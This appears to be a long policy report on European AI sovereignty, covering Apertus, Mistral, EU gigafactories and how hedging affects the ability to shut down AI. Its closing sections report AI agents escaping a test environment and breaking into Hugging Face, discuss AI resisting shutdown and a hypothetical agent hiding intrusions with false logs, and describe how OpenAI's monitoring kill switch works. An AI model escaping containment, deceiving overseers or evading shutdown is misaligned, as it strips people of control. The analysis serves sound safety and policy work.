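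Nearly all of the hardware is American. NVIDIA supplies the chips for Orange's cloud platform, and Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of them. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* described European supercomputers as entirely dependent on chips from a few American firms. If the US banned new sales, Orange could keep using the chips it already owns, but it could not add more or replace broken ones. A ban would therefore take years to seriously affect a company that hosts its own models, whereas a company that relies on a provider's servers can lose access in an evening. For most companies, that protection is probably enough.

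Security fixes are more urgent. If a researcher finds a flaw in vLLM that lets an attacker read other users' requests, companies that use it need a fix within days. vLLM is open source, so they can write the fix themselves, but few have engineers who know the code well enough. Updates can also be dangerous, as the altered versions of LiteLLM showed in March 2026.

Many European companies don't think the extra independence is worth the money. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that they prefer speed and performance, although some experts it quotes see growing interest in sovereignty. ARY News' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* reported that Karine Brunet, Capgemini's chief operating officer, said companies had to weigh the cost of sovereignty against the risk they perceive.

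### Chinese models on European machines

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. According to its own documentation, Large 4 scores higher than any other Western open model on one general index, but lower than these Chinese models. A European company that wants the best backup therefore has to decide whether to trust a model from Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

The most common worry about using a Chinese model is that the company's data will end up in China. That worry is reasonable for DeepSeek's own app or API, which send every question to the provider. But the weights are a file of numbers, and a company that runs them on its own servers decides what data leaves those servers. Reuters reported that Orange compared running a Chinese model on European machines to buying a painting in China and bringing it home.

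The comparison with a painting works for a model that only answers questions. An agent can open files, write code and visit websites, so a misbehaving one could send data out through the tools the company gave it. The company can prevent most of this by blocking the server's internet access and approving each tool separately. It should do the same with an American or French model, since a malicious web page can trick any agent into leaking data.

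Running a model on company servers keeps the data in-house but doesn't make the model's answers reliable. As with Claude at the Pentagon, tests could miss behaviour that a developer designed to appear only rarely, such as writing subtly insecure code. A company can reduce this risk by limiting what the model can access and having people or other software check its code. The model may also avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, which matters much more to a newspaper than to a factory.

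A company may also have to stop using a Chinese model for legal or commercial reasons. Its government might ban the model from public contracts, or an important customer might refuse to buy anything built with it. ChapsVision, which uses Qwen, has won government contracts in France and Germany to replace Palantir, so it has more to lose from such a ban than Renault does. It also uses Mistral's models, but to switch to them it would need to have tested them on the same work before the ban took effect.

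## National AI programmes in Switzerland, France and the European Union

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers still depends on someone to train the next version and on chips from abroad. Governments can try to reduce that dependence for a whole country. Switzerland trains a model with public money, and France relies on a domestic company, Mistral. The European Union wants to pay for part of the computing power at up to seven very large data centres. By December 2026, people were using the Swiss and French models, but the EU had not yet chosen anyone to build the data centres.

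### Switzerland: a model from public institutions

Apertus is a language model from the Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration between the federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL (in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from ten institutions, nine of them Swiss.

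Apertus's developers publish the weights and document the training data, code and methods. Another team with enough computers could therefore repeat or continue the training, which outsiders cannot do with Mistral's models. If the universities lost interest, a ministry or a company could take over. AI Singapore chose Apertus for this openness and adapted it for Southeast Asian languages.

Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the Apertus project, told a conference in Zurich that Switzerland needs its own model because access to foreign AI is not guaranteed. The most visible resource the project uses is computing time on Alps, the national supercomputer in Lugano. Apertus takes up a significant share of the available public computing power, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, admits that not everyone agrees with this allocation. Universities and a public computing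 centre share the work, so the project's cost is hard to compare with the money Mistral raises from investors.

The official website describes Apertus as competitive with the best open models of the same size, but the team's own test results are less favourable. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the 70-billion-parameter version remains well behind open-weight models of similar size, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. This is one engineer's judgement, but he has no obvious reason to understate the quality of a model his company sells to clients.

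Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, added support for images and audio and improved the model's reasoning. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it in a search tool for citizens' questions and found that its answers were more useful than before, but that too many statements still lacked support in the source documents. Liip had not used Apertus for any client.

Translation is the model's strength, because about 40% of its training data is in languages other than English. The canton of Ticino decided to use it to translate administrative documents, and its migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits most. For that office, the model is a hedge against losing access to other AI models. At one byte per parameter, the larger model's weights take up 70 gigabytes and fit on a single H200 chip, so a canton can afford to run its own copy.

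People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but Lavrovsky knows of only about 70 outside deployments, so it is unclear how many others rely on it. More than ten companies host the model, including the telecoms company Swisscom. Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* adds that the provider Phoeniqs runs it in Zurich and Basel. If one host stops offering Apertus, a customer can move to another without changing models.

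The next version is in training on thousands of graphics chips in Alps, the public supercomputer, and should appear in early 2027. Schlag described it as the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure. The size of Alps therefore limits how far Switzerland can catch up, unless the government buys or rents more chips.

### France: a private company as national supplier

The French government does not own Mistral, although the state investment bank Bpifrance holds shares. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. According to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026), South Korea's Samsung led the round, and investors included American funds, the Luxembourg state and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. ASML had become Mistral's largest shareholder a year earlier, with 11% (École Polytechnique, 2025).

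Foreign shareholders with small stakes in Mistral can refuse to provide the large sums the French company needs, though they cannot simply turn off its servers. PYMNTS's *Mistral Raises $3.5 Billion for AI Research in Record EU Funding Round* reports chief executive Arthur Mensch's claim that the new money would give Mistral about as much computing power as Chinese AI laboratories have. Anthropic raised around $100 billion in 2026, nearly thirty times as much as Mistral did in this round.

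Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of power, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres*. It plans to have 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027, including a site in Sweden. Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* reports that Mistral also bought Koyeb, a French cloud company whose software it can use to rent out those machines. Mistral can therefore supply both a model and somewhere to run it, whereas the Swiss universities leave hosting to other companies.

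Mistral's largest model, Large 4, has about fourteen times as many parameters as the larger Apertus model. In autumn 2026 it was closer to the leading models than Apertus was, though its results varied widely between tasks. Mistral has more than 125 corporate customers, including Airbus and HSBC, according to W.Media's *Mistral AI raises €3 billion in record European tech funding round* (2026).

The French armed forces ministry is Mistral's best-documented public customer. It signed a framework agreement with the company on 16 December 2025 and announced it in January 2026. The agreement covers models, software and services for the armed forces and several public bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission. The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*, citing the French magazine *L'Usine Nouvelle*, reports that the agreement runs for three years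 and that its value is secret.

Mistral said it would install its products on France's own infrastructure and train them further on defence data, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. If the ministry holds the weights, Mistral cannot end the service by refusing requests. Anthropic likewise could not end the Pentagon's use of Claude that way. Neither Mistral nor the ministry has published the licence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ministry may keep using the models after the agreement ends.

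The French armed forces ministry already had a hedge before it signed its framework agreement with Mistral AI. Since December 2024 its staff have used GenIAl, a platform for translation, summaries and chat that runs open-weight models on the ministry's own computers. Staff regularly replace the models with newer ones. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* reports that GenIAl had more than 100,000 users by the end of 2025 and that the ministry built it with its own experts to avoid the delays and costs of outside contractors. For office work, GenIAl protects the ministry better than a contract with a national champion, because no single developer can shut it down.

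France has had less success turning its arrangement into a European one. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported in October that Arcadia, a command-and-control project involving Mistral and the defence companies Thales and Safran, had failed to get EU funding. The objection was that the project was too French, at least for now. Governments elsewhere in Europe may see little advantage in depending on a French supplier instead of an American one.

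### The European Union: computing power without a model

The EU's main programme pays for computers and leaves the choice of model to their users. The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train and run very large models. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes them as a source of sovereign computing power for researchers, public bodies and companies.

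Private groups will build and own the sites. The EU and national governments will buy a share of the computing time in advance, which gives the builders a reliable first customer. The table shows the terms for each site in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Chip numbers are in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an older chip used as a common measure.

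| | Medium-sized sites (up to four) | Large sites (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at first | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money at first | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| National money | At least as much as the EU pays | At least as much as the EU pays |

If all seven sites go ahead, they will have at least 220,000 such chips at first and 600,000 after the expansion. JUPITER in Germany, EuroHPC JU's benchmark for the most powerful existing site, has about 24,000. The EU would multiply its public AI computing power many times over, although commercial customers would use much of the new capacity.

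The EU's AI gigafactory programme is meant to raise up to €30 billion. Private investors are supposed to supply €20 billion, the EU €5 billion and national governments together another €5 billion. The EU has firmly committed only €1 billion of its share. The rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not yet agreed. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* compares the programme's total with the more than $600 billion that American technology companies planned to spend on data centres in 2026.

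EuroHPC JU also limits the EU's contribution to 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. If a medium-sized site cost €4.5 billion, including €3 billion for equipment, the EU could pay its maximum of €500 million and national governments could match it. That €1 billion of public money would cover 22% of the total cost, but only €200 million of it is firm.

Some likely bidders doubt that this is a good investment. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing another outlet's report, gives weak demand as the main worry, since few European companies want to rent computers to train their own models. Deutsche Telekom was considering a joint bid in November but remained wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

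Others are going ahead, including Orange and the French telecoms group Iliad, which belong to one consortium, and Telefónica, which leads a Spanish one. e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* reports that a Czech company, České Radiokomunikace, is already building its data centre near Prague and intends to run it even if its bid fails. Public money for the Czech project would therefore buy access to a site that the company plans to run anyway.

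The EU's call for AI gigafactories opened more than half a year late, and its deadlines have slipped since. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium-sized sites from 12 November to 4 February 2027 because some governments needed time to approve their contributions. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives 30 December as the latest deadline for large sites. EuroHPC JU expects sites to open within 18 months of their selection in early 2027, so they should open by the second half of 2028 if there are no further delays. Until then, a European company that loses access to its AI model can turn to the EU's existing supercomputers and the 19 smaller "AI factories" around them, which mainly support research and smaller firms.

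Reuters reported in June that the European Commission had also proposed laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies and reduce reliance on American ones. The European Parliament and national governments must agree on the proposals before they become binding, so they gave no protection when Fable 5 went offline that month.

### Who could withdraw each layer

An AI service depends on several suppliers, and each programme brings a different layer of the service under domestic control. The table lists who could withdraw each layer. The entries are inferences from the published terms and from how such systems work.

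| Layer | Apertus | Mistral's models in the French armed forces | EU gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The US government or Nvidia, for new chips | The US government or Nvidia, for new chips | The US government or the chip makers, for most of the chips a site needs |
| Data centre | Swiss authorities | The French state | The consortium or the host country |
| Cloud operation | The host, or nobody else if users run it themselves | The ministry | The consortium, or a foreign cloud company in the part it rents |
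| Weights | Nobody, once someone has downloaded them | Possibly Mistral, through its licence | The developer of the chosen model, unless its weights are open |
| Staff | The universities and their funders | The ministry and Mistral, each for its own staff | The consortium |
| Updates | The universities | Mistral | The developer of the chosen model |

All three programmes depend on American chips. Alps and Mistral's new data centre run on Nvidia hardware, and the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the gigafactories get chips. A ban on new sales would hurt the EU most, because its sites have yet to buy most of their chips.

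Washington could also attach conditions to the chips it allows Europe to buy. Its November rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies shows it is willing to regulate how foreigners use such chips. The European Commission hopes, in *AI Gigafactories*, that steady demand will lead to European-designed processors and eventually to European manufacturing. In the tender, however, EuroHPC JU only encourages bidders to consider European chips at the expansion stage.

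EuroHPC JU is much stricter about who runs the sites. Every bid must have a coordinator under the effective control of EU member states or their citizens. Staff must carry out critical tasks, such as administration and maintenance, inside the EU. Data from core operations must also stay there, beyond the reach of foreign courts and security agencies. A public body must approve major changes of ownership, so under similar rules SpaceX would have needed permission to buy Cursor.

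Bidders can use foreign software at first, but they must plan to replace it with European-controlled software within four years of the site's opening. A site that opens in late 2028 would have until 2032. Until the software is replaced, the site may need updates that a foreign supplier could withhold.

The largest gap is an exception for major commercial customers. An American cloud company can rent part of a gigafactory and run its own services there without meeting the general sovereignty conditions, although end-user screening still applies. A hospital that buys a model from that company could still lose the service through a US government order, even though the service runs in Europe. EuroHPC JU allows the exception because such customers help to fill the site and pay for it.

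Public bodies have no guaranteed right to the whole machine in an emergency. The operator must make a best effort to prioritise exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large model. If an American order cut off several models at once, governments and paying customers might need the same chips at the same time.

Switzerland has the most control over weights and updates of the three, because it owns the training method as well as the model. France controls where its armed forces run their models but depends on Mistral for the next version. The EU will have computers on its territory but will need a model from an outside developer, possibly Mistral or a Chinese company. None of the three can make specialists stay, and a foreign laboratory could slow down Apertus or Mistral by hiring a few dozen key staff, without cutting off access to any model.

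### What sovereignty costs

The most widely quoted estimate, that European cloud alternatives cost up to 40% more, comes from a remark to Reuters by one executive, Capgemini's Karine Brunet. Brunet probably knows the market well, since Capgemini sells advice on such systems, but she did not say how Capgemini calculated the figure, which services it compared or how often customers pay the maximum.

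It also covers cloud services in general and is of little use for estimating the price of a model. Mistral's Large 4 costs much less per token than the most capable American models, so a company that moves to Mistral on a European cloud might pay more for storage and databases and less for AI. It would also get worse results on the tasks where Mistral is weaker.

A company can treat the premium as insurance:

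Smallest loss worth insuring = yearly premium ÷ yearly chance of a withdrawal

A company that spends €10 million a year on cloud services would pay €4 million more for a European provider at the full 40% premium. If it sees a 2% chance each year of losing its American provider, the premium makes sense only if that loss would cost it more than €200 million. If it moves only the most important fifth of its systems, the premium falls to €800,000 and the threshold to €40 million. The calculation generously assumes that the European service would prevent the whole loss. Nobody knows the real probability, but for most companies a partial move is easier to justify than a complete one.

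National AI programmes also have drawbacks besides their financial cost. Apertus' developers use only data they can document and lawfully include, a restriction that Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says reduces performance. While Alps' chips are training Apertus, other researchers cannot use them.

### Independence or a choice of suppliers

French ministers and Orange have made the strongest case for a European AI service. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said in June that France could not rely on tools from foreign powers, and Orange called for a service that Europe controls and that "will never be switched off on a whim". Orange is bidding for a gigafactory and sells its own AI platform, so it would profit from such a policy.

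Large users of technology tend to want alternatives more than independence. Cedrik Neike of Siemens objected that people confuse sovereignty with self-sufficiency. Ana Paula Assis of IBM similarly told Reuters that the important thing is control where it matters, not the technology's origin. IBM is American and wants to keep its European customers, but the argument is reasonable, because a factory that can switch between four suppliers in an afternoon is safer than one that depends entirely on Mistral.

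This works only if the suppliers do not all answer to the same government. At least one has to be outside US control, and somebody has to build that alternative and keep it up to date. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, came close to combining the two positions. Davies quotes him in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* as saying that sovereignty "is not isolation" and means still being able to act when the rules change overnight.

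Governments have also tried to negotiate continued access. At the G7 summit in June, representatives of several countries asked US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about an arrangement that would let trusted allies keep using restricted American models, according to The Next Web's *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*. The request suggests that these governments did not expect European models to replace the American ones soon. The "trusted partners" Lutnick exempted for Mythos 5 later that month, however, were American companies and agencies.

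Critics think the public programmes are too far behind to be a useful fallback. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, points to the small sum committed and the American chips. For Apertus, the criticism is largely right about programming and agents, where a company would do better to download a stronger open model from France or China, but wrong about translation in Ticino. It is too early to judge the gigafactories, since they might run whichever open model is best in 2028, and a site becomes obsolete more slowly than a model.

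A domestic supplier can withdraw a model too. Mistral could raise its prices or drop a customer. The French government could also order it to stop serving certain foreigners, as the US government did with Anthropic, and those could include German companies. EU law restricts trade barriers between member states but allows exceptions for public security, so a German company might have a good case against the order and still lose access while a court considered it.

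A government can still have disputes with a supplier from its own country, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The French armed forces ministry could have a similar dispute with Mistral if the company's staff, shareholders or foreign customers objected to something the ministry wanted to do. The ministry's best protection would be the ability to replace the model with another on its own machines, as it already can for office work.

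## Whether hedging weakens the ability to switch AI off

A ministry or company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't have to worry about a foreign provider ending the service. But the provider can never shut down that copy, even if the model turns out to be dangerous, and some plans for AI safety depend on someone being able to do so. Keeping a second hosted model ready as a backup leaves the provider's control over the first one intact, and may even make a shutdown easier to order.

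### The argument for an off switch

The argument has four premises:

1. Someone notices that an AI system is behaving dangerously before it does serious harm.
2. One party, such as a provider or a government, can stop the system.
3. That party is willing to stop it.
4. Stopping the system ends the harm.

If all four are true, a developer can release a model it doesn't fully understand and correct a mistake by switching the model off. Hedging mostly affects whether a single party can switch the model off and how willing that party is to do so. A provider is also less likely to notice a problem in copies it doesn't run.

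American politicians from both parties rely on this argument. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, quotes President Trump as saying we "always have something to stop them". Trump spoke as if the switch already existed, while the bill's sponsors think the law has to ensure that it does, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also argues.

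*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that operators can disconnect a model running on known machines, but says that people must first identify the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and be able to interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. That becomes difficult when the activity involves several systems in different organisations, or when a hospital or power company depends on it.

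Other people and programs may also have already acted on the system's output. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an AI agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so the business still has to find out whether the payment went through.

Another objection is that a capable system might resist shutdown. Almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to avoid being switched off. In a standard example, a system told to fetch coffee can't do so if it isn't running. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) points out that this undermines any plan to monitor a model's abilities and shut it down once they become dangerous, since by then the model may be able to prevent it. The paper discusses an unusual remedy, making shutdown the system's main goal. But such a system might first create other powerful systems to make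 sure that its shutdown succeeded.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks a kill switch that outsiders can verify may have to become mandatory, according to a BBC report cited in *When the flooding cannot be stopped* (De Backer, 2026). De Backer thinks nobody in AI will ever feel obliged to use one. That is too strong, because OpenAI twice paused training of its own models in 2026. But those pauses mainly affected research, so they are weaker evidence of whether a provider would switch off a product that earns it billions of dollars.

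### How fast OpenAI stopped its own agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an unusually detailed record of a developer trying to stop its own models.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents in a test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
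| 5–7 July | OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI received a further alert about its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI stopped the tests and found evidence that its agents were behind the attack |
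| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of internal models |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI stopped the tests within about a day of the alert on 19 July. It needed nine more days to find everything that used the models, even though it owned them and controlled the research systems they ran on. The search would have been far harder if thousands of companies had held copies.

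OpenAI had chances to stop the agents before the intrusion. In June its on-call staff let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights this decision. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken control of an internal server, so it took the server offline and revoked their credentials. But it resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. OpenAI had noticed the agents' behaviour but not recognised how dangerous it was. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face after the disclosure to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI.

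OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model rather than destroying it, according to Fortune (2026), so the company could presumably run it again. Shutting down a model by mistake does less harm if the model can be restored.

The incident is a poor guide to how fast a provider can withdraw a public product, because research work runs as many separate jobs that different teams start, whereas public requests pass through a few services. OpenAI said that its public services are more centralised and already have procedures for taking models down, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in less than five hours.

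In November OpenAI announced a faster switch for its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job that uses a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains the steps:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number, linked to an approved safety case.
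2. The job attaches this number to each request it sends to a model.
3. Before answering, the software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room refuses permission and the model produces nothing more.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers, so an attacker or an agent can't escape control by disabling the switch. After a stop, the job's own program keeps running without the model, so someone still has to deal with whatever it is doing.

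OpenAI now also expects teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a warning is a false alarm. Under that rule, the staff who saw the June alert would have needed a reason to let the test continue. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports OpenAI's claim that a monitor detected another agent reaching the internet in September, and that the company then paused training of its most powerful models until 1 October. All of these figures come from OpenAI, and no outsider seems to have published a test of the system.

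### What each hedge does to the switch

A person who wants to switch off "an AI" may mean a single deployment, such as one bank's customer-service agent, or one model everywhere, as the US government did with Fable 5, or every model above some level of capability. The entries in this table are inferences from how each hedge works.

| Hedge | Stopping one deployment | Stopping one model everywhere | Stopping all models above some capability |
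|---|---|---|---|
| Routing and failover | The provider can stop its own model, but the application may carry on with another | The provider's switch still works, and customers lose less | Harder, because work moves to any strong model still running |
| Contract terms | May delay a commercial cut-off, but rarely an emergency one | The same | Little effect, because a law or order overrides them |
| Self-hosting an open-weight model | The customer can stop it, as can its cloud company or a government with power over either | Nobody can stop every copy | Fails unless governments can find and control the machines |
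| Sovereign AI | The state that runs the copy can stop it, but a foreign provider can't | Every state with a copy has to act | States have to agree and check on each other |

Failover can interfere with a shutdown even when the target is a single deployment. Suppose a bank's agent starts sending customers' money to the wrong accounts because of a bad instruction, and the model provider blocks the bank's API key. The bank's gateway receives an error and sends the agent's next step to another provider's model, which follows the same bad instruction. The bank has to stop the agent at the gateway or cut the agent's access to the payment system. According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises that stopping an agent's own program may not be enough, and that organisations may need to cut its network access.

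A gateway is also a convenient place for the customer to install its own off switch. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular advises sending agents' requests through a gateway, where staff can watch for unusual behaviour. The article also raises the question of whether the software vendor or the customer's head of IT should have the authority to stop an agent. With a hosted model, either one can usually stop the agent.

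Failover is a more serious obstacle when the goal is to stop every powerful model. Something similar happened inside OpenAI in August, after it restricted its Astra model over possible dangerous hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the share of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, while other models' allocation rose by 17.2% and made up for about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI succeeded in restricting Astra and was not trying to halt its other models. But if governments ordered a general halt and missed one large provider, customers' gateways would move work to that provider within seconds.

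Contract terms hardly weaken the ability to switch AI off in an emergency, because most providers reserve the right to suspend service immediately. Microsoft's promise to fight orders against its European cloud in court is the clearest exception, since a judge could suspend an order while the case continued. That delay would be harmful if the order concerned a dangerous model.

Self-hosting weakens the ability to switch AI off more than other hedges do, but the developer gives up that ability when it publishes the weights, because it can't recall them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by independent experts that many governments support, finds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. When Siemens downloads a copy of Qwen, it makes a complete shutdown of Qwen slightly less likely,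 but Alibaba had already lost the power to order one. Siemens' copy doesn't affect Anthropic's ability to switch off a closed model such as Claude.

Customers who hedge still have influence, because their demand encourages developers to publish weights. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* reports that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models by 3 August 2026. Microsoft and Nvidia, which sells the chips to run these models, were among the first to sign.

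A closed model also becomes harder to switch off if the developer lets customers run it privately, as some companies hope to do. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, trains it further for hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations and hides this from the firm with false logs. The developer can't stop the agent because the licence gives it no control over the firm's version or machines. A bank that negotiated its own copy of a frontier model would put the developer in the same position.

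### When a shutdown is worth its cost

The best argument for hedging is that customers with a fallback suffer less when a model disappears, so a provider or government has less reason to hesitate before switching it off. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and urges organisations to plan for one. An official who expects hospitals to fail if a model stops will wait for better evidence of danger than one who knows the hospitals have a backup.

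A simple model shows how this benefit compares with the loss of control. Let H be the harm averted if every copy of a model stops, f the share of copies that a shutdown reaches, and C the cost of the disruption. A shutdown is worthwhile when

f × H > C

The numbers in the table are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars. In the last case, customers host 30% of the copies themselves, and some of the others have no backup.

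| Customers' position | f | C | A shutdown is worthwhile if H exceeds | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 1 | 10 | 10 | None |
| Hosted failover | 1 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 30% of copies self-hosted | 0.7 | 3 | 4.3 | 30% |

Both hedges lower the level of danger at which it makes sense to order a shutdown. Hosted failover leaves no copies of the model running afterwards. Self-hosting leaves some running, and the harm they do grows with the danger. If nobody orders a shutdown, the total loss is H, the harm the model does. If somebody does, the total loss is C + (1 − f) × H, where C is the loss from the shutdown itself and f is the share of the harm it prevents.

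| Harm if nothing stops (H) | Total loss, no hedge | Total loss, hosted failover | Total loss, 30% self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (no shutdown) | 2 | 3 (no shutdown) |
| 5 | 5 (no shutdown) | 2 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 33 |

With these numbers, self-hosting leaves society slightly better off than having no hedge when H is 5 or 20, because it reduces the loss from a shutdown. When H is above about 23, self-hosting leaves society worse off, because 3 + 0.3 × H is more than 10. At 100, the total loss is more than three times the loss without a hedge. A company that worries about ordinary faults and one that worries about catastrophes could therefore make this same calculation and reach opposite conclusions about open weights.

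Officials seldom know whether a danger is real. If they think there is only a one in ten chance that it is, H has to be ten times as large before a shutdown makes sense on average. The threshold is then 100 with no hedge, 20 with hosted failover and about 43 with self-hosting. Keeping the losses from a shutdown small is therefore most valuable when the evidence is weak, as it was for OpenAI's staff in June.

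In the model, harm falls in proportion to the number of copies stopped. This assumption is reasonable if each copy gives bad medical advice to its own users. It is much too optimistic if one copy is enough to attack a power grid, because stopping 70% of the copies might then prevent very little harm. It could also be too pessimistic, since the self-hosted copies may belong to careful companies that use them for low-risk tasks such as sorting letters.

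Hosted failover also loses its advantage if the order covers the backup. In a general halt, a customer with accounts at Anthropic and OpenAI loses both, and the cost returns to 10 or more. A customer whose backup is an older model, too weak for the halt to cover, can still use it. Authorities that want to keep the cost of a general halt low should therefore care more about whether companies keep weaker models ready than about how many providers they have.

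Some lawmakers treat fallbacks as part of a shutdown. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill could require developers to move services that depend on a model to a backup system or an earlier version. The Fable 5 order is also consistent with the theory that fallbacks make a shutdown easier, because most customers could easily go back to what they had used before. But there is no public evidence that officials considered this.

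### What governments can order

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one ability before ordering a complete shutdown. Any order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The developer would carry it out, preserve the weights and records, and notify users where possible. According to Anadolu Agency, the triggers include a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

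The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, earn their operator at least $500 million a year, and are offered to outside users. A company that runs a downloaded model for its own staff would rarely meet these tests, so the bill would not cover most self-hosted copies.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes events during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, while the intrusion began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, also contains an emergency shutdown power.

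The European Union already has a power to withdraw models. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, a European Commission page with the text of the EU's AI Act, lists three things that the Commission may ask a provider of a general-purpose model to do:

- take steps to comply with its duties under the act
- reduce the risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU
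- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

Before asking a provider to remove a model, the European Commission's AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. The AI Act uses the word "request", but another article lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. There seems to be no public case of the Commission using it to remove a model.

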